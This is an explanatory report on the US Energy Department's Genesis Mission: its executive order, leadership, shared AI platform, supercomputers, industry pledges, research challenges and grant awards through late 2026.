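# The Genesis Mission: the US Energy Department's national AI-for-science effort

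## What did the executive order create, and how does it fit the Trump administration's AI policy?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) runs most of it. The programme connects the supercomputers, instruments and data of DOE's national laboratories with private companies' AI models on a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). DOE also pays research teams to use AI on problems the government considers nationally important, such as fusion power and the supply of rare-earth metals. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the programme's funding for fiscal 2027.

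DOE funds much of the country's physical science and maintains the nuclear arsenal through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories, while Argonne, Oak Ridge and most of the others do largely unclassified research. Weapons designers have relied on simulation since the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, which is one reason DOE has spent decades buying very large computers. When Trump signed the order, the three fastest supercomputers in the public TOP500 ranking were all at DOE laboratories: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The laboratories also run particle accelerators and X-ray sources, whose measurements could be used to train scientific AI. The mission could draw on roughly 40,000 scientists,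 engineers and technical staff, according to *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (Department of Energy, 2025).

### What the order requires

An executive order can direct how federal agencies use the powers and money they already have, but only Congress can give them more. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to use federal scientific data, which it calls "the world's largest collection of such datasets", to train foundation models for science, large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The order also calls for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The White House (2025), in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, described the result as a "closed-loop" platform, meaning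 that the outcome of one experiment goes back into the AI system that helps choose the next.

Two officials share authority over the mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries it out within DOE, where he sets priorities, operates the Platform and writes the rules for outside partners. Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), provides "general leadership". He works through the National Science and Technology Council, where federal agencies coordinate their research. Wright can commit laboratories and computers, while Kratsios can convene other agencies and try to align their programmes, as far as existing law permits. Both help draw up the list of research problems, called the National Science and Technology Challenges. Wright had to propose at least 20, and Kratsios then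 had to review them and gather additions from other agencies.

Wright's proposals had to span six priority fields, which come from a White House memorandum of September 2025:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

The wording leaves room for other fields, and from the first day DOE added basic science and the upkeep of the nuclear stockpile.

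The order provided no money, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, to qualify the Platform's first demonstration, the expanded list of challenges, other agencies' use of the Platform, the plan for bringing in their data, the funding competitions and the fellowships. A closing clause puts the same condition on the whole order. Wright and Kratsios could therefore start with their agencies' existing resources, but anything larger needed funding from Congress. Trump set no date for the fellowships, and the Department of Energy did not launch them until October 2026. They offered graduate students training at national laboratories and with companies, as the department explained in *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American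 Scientific Leadership* (2026).

For most of the rest, Trump set deadlines, counted in days from 24 November 2025.

| Time allowed | Calendar date | What the Energy Secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify computing, storage and networking resources, including those available from companies |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
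| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities that could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026, then every year | Report to the president |

Nearly all of these deadlines call for inventories, plans or reviews. Only the August deadline calls for a working capability, and the Secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" it for one challenge. The annual report must cover the state of the Platform, scientific results, student participation and partnerships with companies. It goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office, and the order does not require DOE to publish it.

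### Who runs it

Wright could name a political appointee to handle daily operations, and he chose Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and former head of research at IBM. Gil was still the mission's director in September 2026, according to DOE's mission page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

The technical director is Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore. He earlier led the modelling behind the fusion ignition experiment at the National Ignition Facility, the laboratory's giant laser, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD*. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) list the rest of the technical team: Rick Stevens of Argonne as deputy, and two leaders each for models, infrastructure, data and partnerships. Each pair, including Spears and Stevens, has one person from a weapons laboratory and one from a laboratory that does mainly open science. This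 looks deliberate, since the Platform has to serve both kinds of work. NNSA also has its own lead for the mission, Charles Ball, a former Pentagon official who spent more than 25 years at Livermore, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA*.

### The goal of doubling research productivity

DOE set the mission's headline target, doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, in its press release on the day of the signing. Trump's order does not include this target. It refers only to multiplying the return on public research money and raising the productivity of the workforce.

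DOE has since repeated the target with different wording. Its website *Genesis Mission* applies it to "research and innovation". In July 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) referred to doubling "scientific productivity" but did not mention the ten-year period. None of these statements defines productivity or gives a starting value. Taken literally, doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. The contents the order lists for the annual report would not show whether that is happening, because they include advances, publications and prototypes but not output relative to the money or people involved. DOE did not announce a metascience initiative (research on how research works) to support the goal until October 2026.

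Gil's team has used a higher figure for individual problems. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) include the question of which ten-year problem 200 dedicated researchers could solve in two years, given unlimited frontier AI, the largest supercomputers and robotic laboratories. A fivefold gain on a few chosen problems is compatible with a much smaller gain across American science, so success on those problems would be weak evidence of a wider gain.

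### What Genesis took over from FASST

Much of the design had already been proposed under President Biden, in DOE's 2024 plan for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, pointed out that FASST would also have coordinated the national laboratories and their supercomputers and integrated their datasets. A Senate bill to authorise FASST never became law, and DOE never carried the programme out.

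Genesis kept that core, and Trump's order added fixed dates and a White House official responsible for drawing in other agencies, neither of which FASST had. Safe and trustworthy AI models, one of the main aims in DOE's plans for FASST, became less prominent. The order's safeguards cover protecting data, securing computer systems and vetting users, but nothing in it deals with testing how the AI models themselves behave.

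### Its place in the administration's AI policy

The order presents Genesis as part of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. In that plan, as Hendrix recounts, the administration promised to build the world's largest and best collection of AI-ready scientific data and called such data a "national strategic asset". McKenzie described Genesis as a significant expansion of this promise. The order added computers, models and robotic laboratories to the plan's datasets and made one department responsible.

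The stated reason for urgency is competition. Trump opened the order by saying the country is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The rival is clearly China, though neither the order nor DOE's launch release names it; DOE wrote of reducing dependence on "foreign adversaries". Spears (2026) used more military language in the abstract of a talk, *The Genesis Mission*. He said the aims were higher productivity and "innovation overmatch", meaning the ability to deal with new threats faster than adversaries can.

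Genesis also fits the administration's preference for building AI over regulating it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the administration eliminated Biden's AI policies at once, then used the Action Plan to look for more rules to remove. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order also addressed security, but through stronger cyber defences and coordination with companies, as Pompilio (2026) explained in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. In September the vice president again praised working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order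 and industry accord*. Genesis puts this preference into practice, since the same companies supply it with models and computing.

In 2026 the administration extended the approach to quantum computing. In September the Department of Energy opened a competition to speed up work on the first fault-tolerant quantum computer, one whose results stay reliable even when its parts make errors. In October, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) listed eight scientific applications to guide what the department now calls the Quantum Genesis Mission.

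On 21 July 2026, OSTP published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a wider plan for American science. *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (UIDP, 2026), a briefing for universities and companies that do research together, summarises the plan's argument. OSTP considers the postwar model of federally funded university science out of date because American companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. It wants more money to go to individual scientists and less to established institutions, with faster grants, shared federal facilities and joint centres with industry. UIDP sees Genesis as the first major test of this plan. That is fair for the shared facilities and mixed teams, but less so for the grant reforms, because DOE is testing some of those separately. For instance, a "golden ticket" pilot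 in DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, gives reviewers more freedom to back a risky idea.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The vocabulary of DOE's announcements changed during 2026. In July the department wrote of "AI-enabled scientific workflows". On 8 October it announced further grants in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and wrote that the projects would produce discoveries "with Super Intelligence (SI)".

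This happened because Trump instructed agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump had tried out the new name at the United Nations shortly before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The official reason, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence.

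The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that SI covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition for Congress. In the AI industry, by contrast, "superintelligence" usually means a still hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. DOE does not claim that its grants involve such a system. Giella noticed that half of the 12 larger projects in the October announcement still have "AI" in their titles, and one of them is a computer model of a fusion device for simulating and improving its operation.

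### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

Trump's order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Several of DOE's laboratories began as Manhattan Project sites. Kratsios told Fox News that Genesis was the largest mobilisation of federal science since the Apollo Moon programme. Gil also stresses urgency in the Argonne slides, telling staff, "We are going to act with an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable".

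The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak when it comes to the goal. The Manhattan Project had one product, and everyone who knew of it could tell whether it worked. Genesis covers a long list of problems in many fields, and DOE has not defined the overall target.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is even weaker on funding. That project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or over $30 billion in today's dollars. Trump's order provided no money, and Congress had appropriated about $300 million for Genesis by late July 2026, according to UIDP.

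In principle, Genesis differs most from the Manhattan Project in secrecy, though the difference is smaller in practice. The Manhattan Project was hidden even from most of Congress. Genesis has a public website and open grant competitions, and DOE promises to let qualified outside researchers and companies use parts of the Platform. In a *Science* article the day after the launch, which McKenzie quotes, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote that AI-assisted results need data, methods and code "available for public scrutiny". But the Platform must also serve nuclear weapons work, and Trump's order subjects outside users to vetting, export controls and classification rules. The order also lets companies keep trade secrets and leaves DOE to decide who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

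## How does the shared platform work, and what do companies contribute?

The Platform is mostly software that connects computers, instruments and data that DOE's laboratories already have. Its main component for unclassified research is the American Science Cloud, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a system that "federates rather than centralizes". Each laboratory keeps its own machines and files, but they share a login, a set of rules and a standard way for software at one site to send requests to another. Scientists can then process an X-ray source's measurements near the instrument, which helps when an experiment produces too much data to copy around the country.

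Congress provided $40 million for the American Science Cloud (AmSC) about four months before Trump signed the order, and Genesis then adopted the project. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes it as a cloud-like layer over DOE's existing computing and network facilities, with "virtually nothing" to do with commercial cloud providers. *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, by the project's product manager (Bard, 2026), describes a design that includes commercial clouds, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sit on the project's industry council. But as of 18 May, researchers could submit jobs remotely only to DOE's own computing centres at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026).

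### Logging in and choosing a model

A scientist who works with several laboratories normally needs an account at each. The Platform instead uses federated identity, in which one institution checks who the user is and the others accept the result. Bard attributes many of the difficulties to policy and governance, since each laboratory has to trust the others' checks.

According to American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* guide, the single sign-on so far accepts logins from Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the SLAC accelerator laboratory. Staff at the three weapons laboratories use a DOE-wide login, which may work only from their laboratory's network. Most others apply for a new account and wait for approval. Computing time and model access go to projects, so a project's lead researcher or deputy also has to approve each member.

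Once logged in, a researcher can use the Model Access Gateway, which offers models from several companies at one address. AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, but the gateway counts each request against the project's allocation, so the researcher does not have to buy anything. The researcher picks a model and creates a key, a string of characters that identifies the user to the gateway. According to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *MADA Setup Reference Card v2* (2026), setting up one agent tool only requires creating this key and copying it, with the gateway's address, into the tool's settings. Bard's design uses OpenAI's request format, which many existing programs already support. The gateway also offers open models that run on DOE's own computers, according to Childers.

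In late October 2026, the gateway was still open only to approved teams with Phase I awards, the mission's smaller and shorter grants, according to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page. Those teams had a chat page, a basic tool for building agents and a way to connect their own software. The page listed agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations as "planned but not yet active".

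### Agents, tools and data

A language model produces only text, so an agent needs some way to run a simulation or search a database. The Platform relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A laboratory puts a small server in front of a program, such as a simulation code.
2. The server gives the agent a list of the program's functions and the inputs each one needs.
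3. The agent's model picks a function and fills in the inputs.
4. The server runs the program and returns the result, which the model uses to decide what to do next.

Because the format is standard, a laboratory can write one server and any compatible agent can use it. DOE's laboratories have written some of these tools, and users can add their own. DOE also points teams to ready-made agent software. URSA organises scientific workflows, MADA has tools for running simulations, and Academy manages agents spread over several computers.

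The data layer is mainly a directory. American Science Cloud's *Data Catalog* page calls it a "catalog of catalogs" that records where each dataset is and how to access it, while most of the files stay at the laboratories. A listed dataset may not be usable for training, because old measurements may lack units, labels or a record of how the instrument was set up. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

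### One experiment from login to result

The clearest example of the layers working together is the Advanced Light Source at Berkeley, where scientists scan samples with X-rays and use computers to reconstruct three-dimensional images. Its staff lead SYNAPS-I, a Genesis project that builds AI tools for several X-ray and neutron facilities, and have tried parts of the Platform on real work. The table combines their experience, as Lee reports it, with the workflow in Bard's slides.

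| Step | What happens | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | The researcher uses a Berkeley login | Working for approved users |
| Choose a model | The researcher picks a model in the gateway and creates a key | Working for approved Phase I teams |
| Find earlier data | The researcher or an agent searches the catalogue for similar scans | Early users only |
| Scan and transfer | The instrument scans the sample and the Platform sends the data to a supercomputer | In use at the light source |
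| Reconstruct | The Platform's scheduler starts the job that builds the image | In use at the light source |
| Analyse | A trained model, kept ready on the Platform, interprets the image | Planned |
| Choose the next experiment | An agent reads the result and adjusts the instrument or starts another run | Reported at laboratories, planned as a general service |

The two steps in use at the light source make existing work more convenient. Dylan McReynolds, who leads the facility's data platforms programme, told Lee that the team could do all this before, using an outside company for file transfer. Common tools make methods easier to maintain and to share with other facilities. McReynolds expected larger savings from the analysis step, because the team would no longer have to reload its models for every dataset. That service was not ready. American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine* page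 is a placeholder, with its status still to be decided.

The evidence for the last step is weaker. In December 2025 Gil told a House committee that DOE already had workflows in which software took a scientist's question, reserved supercomputer time, analysed the results and triggered an experiment. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* quotes the claim without naming an instrument or a result. A one-off workflow built by specialists at one laboratory is also much easier to build than a service any approved team can use.

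The laboratories have equipment that could be included. Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge pioneered robotic laboratories for materials science. In December 2025 Wright announced another at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It is unclear whether Platform users elsewhere can book time on any of these and run them remotely.

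### Design targets

The team building the infrastructure is aiming well beyond this. In April 2026, Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* fact sheet set four main targets:

- serving "trillions of tokens per minute" to DOE scientists
- keeping hundreds of agents running at once on long scientific tasks
- training foundation models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns
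- operating in open, restricted and classified environments

The first target is hard to take literally. Even one trillion tokens a minute would be 25 million for each of the roughly 40,000 people the mission can draw on. Hundreds of agents would also use far less than a trillion. The target may be a loose statement of ambition, and DOE does not appear to have published any measurements of progress toward it.

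The classified version of the platform is the hardest to assess from outside because DOE has published very little about its progress. The American Science Cloud covers open science, so weapons work needs a separate environment with its own copies of models and data.

### The new supercomputers

DOE announced four new machines in October 2025, a month before the executive order, and later made them part of Genesis. The sizes below come from those announcements.

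| Machine | Laboratory | Builders | Announced size | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Due in 2026, opening not confirmed |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Planned |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, with Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Part of a $1 billion partnership with Discovery | Online |
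| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Successor to Frontier | Delivery planned for 2028 |

Lux is the only one of these supercomputers that DOE has clearly put into service for the mission. DOE's first-anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), lists it as the mission's first AI supercomputer.

Lux also shows how the new partnerships differ from ordinary procurement. Gina Tourassi, who directs the American Science Cloud, said in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that Oak Ridge leases the machine. The laboratory operates it and supplies the space, power, cooling and data. In the same article, Wright described the general approach as making "a business deal that works for industry and government" without a long process. This approach probably helped DOE get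 Lux running in under a year. It also makes the terms of each deal more important, because outsiders have less chance to examine them when negotiations are quick.

### The July demonstration and the August deadline

After several delays and false starts, DOE showed the Platform publicly on 22 July 2026, at a summit in a Washington hotel. Spears told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." The demonstration was a recorded video showing the single sign-on, the gateway, simulation agents, laboratory datasets and MCP tools. Some attendees were slightly disappointed that it was a recording, while others were glad to see the work in progress, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

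A recording can show what the system is meant to do, but it is weak evidence that a new user could do the same. A tour alone would also fall short of the order, which required a working capability on at least one challenge by 21 August. DOE does not appear to have announced that it met this deadline, or to have named a challenge on which it demonstrated the whole Platform. The closest public example is SYNAPS-I, whose team demonstrated its discovery process on the Platform at a Washington technology fair in May.

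The American Science Cloud had a later target date anyway. Its data catalogue page gives 1 October 2026 for the "minimum viable product", the first version with enough functions to be useful. Bard describes that version as a "pre-production environment", so even on schedule it would not have been a finished service.

In August, GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the Platform. The funding entitled them to access, but each team still had to complete a questionnaire and wait for approval before it could start.

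### What companies have pledged

Companies entered the mission in two stages. On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. Most were companies, and they fell into a few groups:

- **AI developers:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Chip and computer makers:** AMD, Cerebras, Dell, Groq, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia
- **Cloud providers:** Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Oracle
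- **AI-for-science start-ups:** Periodic Labs and Radical AI, among others

A memorandum of this kind usually records an intention to cooperate and is not a contract to supply anything. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either answered a request for information or already had related projects with DOE. In the announcement, the department gives no amounts but promises that products made for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one supplier's hardware.

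The second stage was the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE launched on 9 February 2026. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs it through a partnership body called TechWerx. Members contribute computing, tokens, expertise or other support. By 22 July the Consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil put the number of participating organisations at around 70 in November.

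The value of the pledges grew faster than the number of members. DOE announced more than $800 million in pledges in July. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 partners on 8 October. The total reached $2.5 billion by late November. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the October total, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, which together make up about 70% of it.

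These sums are not comparable to a $2.5 billion research budget, because the October pledges are AI tools and computing credits, which a company values at its own prices and can supply for less. The sums also cover different periods. Nvidia's contribution runs over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), which would average $200 million a year. The July total included some direct funding, but DOE did not give the share. There is also no public figure for how much of the promised computing researchers have received.

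Anthropic's standing has been the least certain among the partners. In February 2026, during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on military use of its products, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic went to court. It was nevertheless one of the contributors in October.

### What companies receive in return

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists access to DOE data, expertise and infrastructure as the benefits of Consortium membership. Suppliers to the American Science Cloud also benefit commercially, because they can test their technology on extremely demanding scientific and national security work and design products with DOE researchers. Scientists who learn to work with a company's models or chips may also keep buying them after the free credits run out.

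Membership can also help companies find research partners. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the Consortium is responsible for identifying partnerships and strengthening responses to funding competitions. In the mission's main competition, large teams had to include a private-sector partner. Wilkinson found that companies were the most common type of participant in the first 278 awards.

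IFP supports the partnerships but warns against "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". It argues that companies lead in AI for science and have more computing, talent and money than the laboratories, so public researchers need to learn from them and use their resources or they will fall behind. If only the companies learned from a partnership, the laboratories would have less to offer in the next one.

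There is a reasonable case for sharing data generously. As IFP points out, Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its protein-structure model. Both the company and biology gained a great deal. But that database was open to everyone, and the concern is much stronger if a few partners get data that their competitors and university scientists cannot use.

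Whether that will happen depends on terms that are mostly not public. In announcing the memoranda, the Consortium and the July pledges, DOE did not state whether a company may train its own commercial models on laboratory data, what it may retain from researchers' requests, or who owns a discovery made with its model. The order left the question of ownership to DOE.

Department of Energy slides from May 2026 describe how the laboratories will control their data. Each data owner will be responsible for preparing datasets and deciding who may use them. A "data contract" sets the conditions for joining the Platform, and green, yellow and red zones separate different levels of security. For joint projects, IFP recommends further protecting sensitive intellectual property by letting each partner see only some of the data or models.

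The Consortium may influence these rules. Its working groups cover data sharing, data governance and compliance standards, according to FedScoop. Companies have useful expertise here, but some would be helping to write standards for data they want to use.

Dependence on a single supplier is probably a smaller risk. The gateway lets researchers switch between models without rewriting much software, and it includes open models that DOE can run itself.

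### Security worries

At the December 2025 hearing, members of the House science committee asked about the dangers of AI agents acting without limits and adversaries reverse-engineering the mission's models. Gil promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", then argued that the country's success would depend on moving faster. He had already said that the only failure he could see was moving too slowly.

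Gil gave more detail early in 2026 in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). He described teams that use AI to attack their own systems while others defend them, and then fix the weaknesses they find. He said this testing had been part of the work "from day one" and that the teams were also considering counterintelligence.

That is a sensible way to guard against hacking and theft, but how much it helps depends on the model. Gil told the committee that some Genesis models would be open-weight, so anyone, including an adversary, could download them. Others would be classified, and DOE would treat them like sensitive data. Decisions are harder for the models in between, which are trained on unclassified data that could still help a rival or a weapons programme.

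Gil's public answers deal less directly with agents. On the Platform, an agent that reaches models through a researcher's key can use only the project's allocation, and data owners can refuse access. These controls do not ensure that an agent makes good decisions with an instrument it is allowed to operate, and the gateway's tools for evaluating models were still inactive in late October.

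## What research does it fund, and what has it produced?

In February 2026 DOE published the first 26 National Science and Technology Challenges. They cover most of the department's work, from particle physics to nuclear waste. DOE drew most of them from projects already under way at its laboratories, according to IFP. The table sorts the challenge titles from DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* by purpose, though several would fit in more than one group.

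| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6 | Nuclear reactors, fusion, the electricity grid, underground oil, gas and heat, data centres, buildings |
| Basic science and its tools | 8 | Particle and nuclear physics, quantum systems, quantum algorithms, materials design, water prediction, particle accelerators, robotic laboratories, nuclear research facilities |
| Manufacturing and supply | 4 | Industrial processes, biotechnology, microelectronics, critical minerals |
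| Nuclear weapons and security | 5 | Weapons design and production, weapons materials, tracing nuclear material to its source, detecting proliferation, responding to nuclear threats |
| DOE's own operations | 3 | Nuclear clean-up, safety paperwork at hazardous sites, digitising eight decades of nuclear records |

Only some of the challenges have numerical targets. For the grid, DOE wants decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster and the cost and reliability of electricity to improve by at least 10%. At hazardous nuclear sites, it wants to halve the time staff spend on planning and documents. For the clean-up challenge, DOE promises a "significant" reduction in its remaining liability, which it puts at $540 billion, but doesn't say how large the reduction will be.

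In July 2026 Gil announced that the list would grow to 33, with some challenges expanded and others added, as Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Many of the additions came from other agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes several of them:

- The health department will combine long-term health studies with federal data on chemicals to look for the causes of chronic disease.
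- DOE's supercomputers will train models on data from hundreds of rare subtypes of childhood cancer.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records and genetic data to find disease risks earlier.
- NASA and DOE will use AI agents to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

More computing will probably help some of these much more than others. NASA already has more data than its scientists can examine, while a rare childhood cancer may have too few patients for a model to learn much from.

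### How the grant competition worked

The first Genesis research money went mostly to DOE's own laboratories. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, including $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which Argonne leads. ModCon builds scientific AI models and gives start-up money to teams in particular fields.

In March 2026 DOE made $293.76 million available through a competition open to universities and companies as well as its laboratories. The competition had 21 topics, divided into about 99 focus areas. Seventeen of the topics came from the February list, and DOE added four: updating old scientific software, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and fluid flow in energy equipment.

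The competition's topics included none of the five weapons and security challenges. The Department of Energy named six of its offices as sponsors, and NNSA was not one of them. The weapons laboratories could still lead projects in the competition, but NNSA's own challenges need separate funding.

Teams could apply for two sizes of award. *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges* (Klein, 2026) gives the amounts, and Granted AI's *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission to Fund AI-Powered Research* explains who had to be on each team.

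| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Duration | Nine months | Three years |
| Required partners | At least two of: a national laboratory, a company, an academic institution | At least one national laboratory and one company |
| Application deadline | 28 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |

Companies had to cover at least 20% of the cost of research, or 50% for demonstrations and commercial uses. DOE used "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary grants and let it pay teams as they reach milestones.

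Phase I teams can also apply for Phase II money, but the deadline is 17 December 2026, less than five months after DOE announced the first winners. Teams therefore have to propose a three-year project when they are little more than halfway through their nine-month one.

### Who won

On 22 July DOE selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Gil told Axios that the competition had drawn over 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as DOE's next largest (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). That suggests a success rate of about one in 18. The rate for full applications may be higher, because the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) counts "submissions" over six weeks, and large teams had handed in only letters of intent by the end of that period.

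On 8 October DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six more Phase I awards. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, meaning a computer model that engineers keep matched to the real machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign will look for molecules that help extract rare-earth metals. Other teams will work on geothermal energy, enzymes, rugged microchips and quantum error correction.

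Selected teams are not guaranteed funding. The Department of Energy warned in July that it still had to negotiate with each team and could withdraw an offer for any reason.

### Two totals that do not add up

The July and October announcements add up to 296 projects, but DOE gives the total as 297 and has not explained the difference. It may have added a project between the two announcements or counted one of the earlier seed projects.

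DOE gave no dollar total in July, as Nuclear News pointed out, but the published award sizes suggest about $200–270 million. The October awards bring the total to about $360–430 million, well above the $293.76 million DOE had advertised.

The most likely explanation is that the advertised sum covers only the first year of the longer awards. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) describes the lab's $60 million Phase II award for the Prometheus project as "subject to appropriations", so later payments depend on Congress. The estimate below assumes that yearly payments are equal and that Prometheus was the only Phase II award in July.

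| Awards | Full value | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 283 Phase I projects | $142–212 million | $142–212 million |
| Prometheus | $60 million | $20 million |
| 12 other Phase II projects | $159 million | $53 million |
| Total | About $360–430 million | About $215–285 million |

The first-year total fits within $293.76 million, but the full value exceeds it. DOE has not confirmed this accounting. If it is right, about $146 million of the Phase II funding DOE has announced must still come from later budgets.

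Prometheus is also four times the published maximum for a Phase II award, and DOE's announcement gave no reason for the exception.

### Prometheus: AI for building and running reactors

Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus with Argonne, Oak Ridge and Sandia, four universities and more than 20 companies, including the reactor developers TerraPower, X-energy and Oklo. The partners want to reduce the time and cost of building new nuclear plants. Argonne says part of the problem is that engineering teams work in separate systems and repeat old work for each new design.

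Prometheus will use AI agents at each stage:

1. **Design.** Agents generate and check reactor designs, and pass changes between engineering teams. If one team alters a coolant pipe, for example, the system could alert the teams responsible for heat flow and structural strength.
2. **Licensing.** Agents compare the design with past regulatory decisions and prepare documents for DOE or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors. Each claim should be traceable to its supporting analysis.
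3. **Manufacturing and construction.** AI plans production, works out the order of construction tasks and helps with inspections.
4. **Operation.** AI watches the plant's data for unusual behaviour and recommends what to do.

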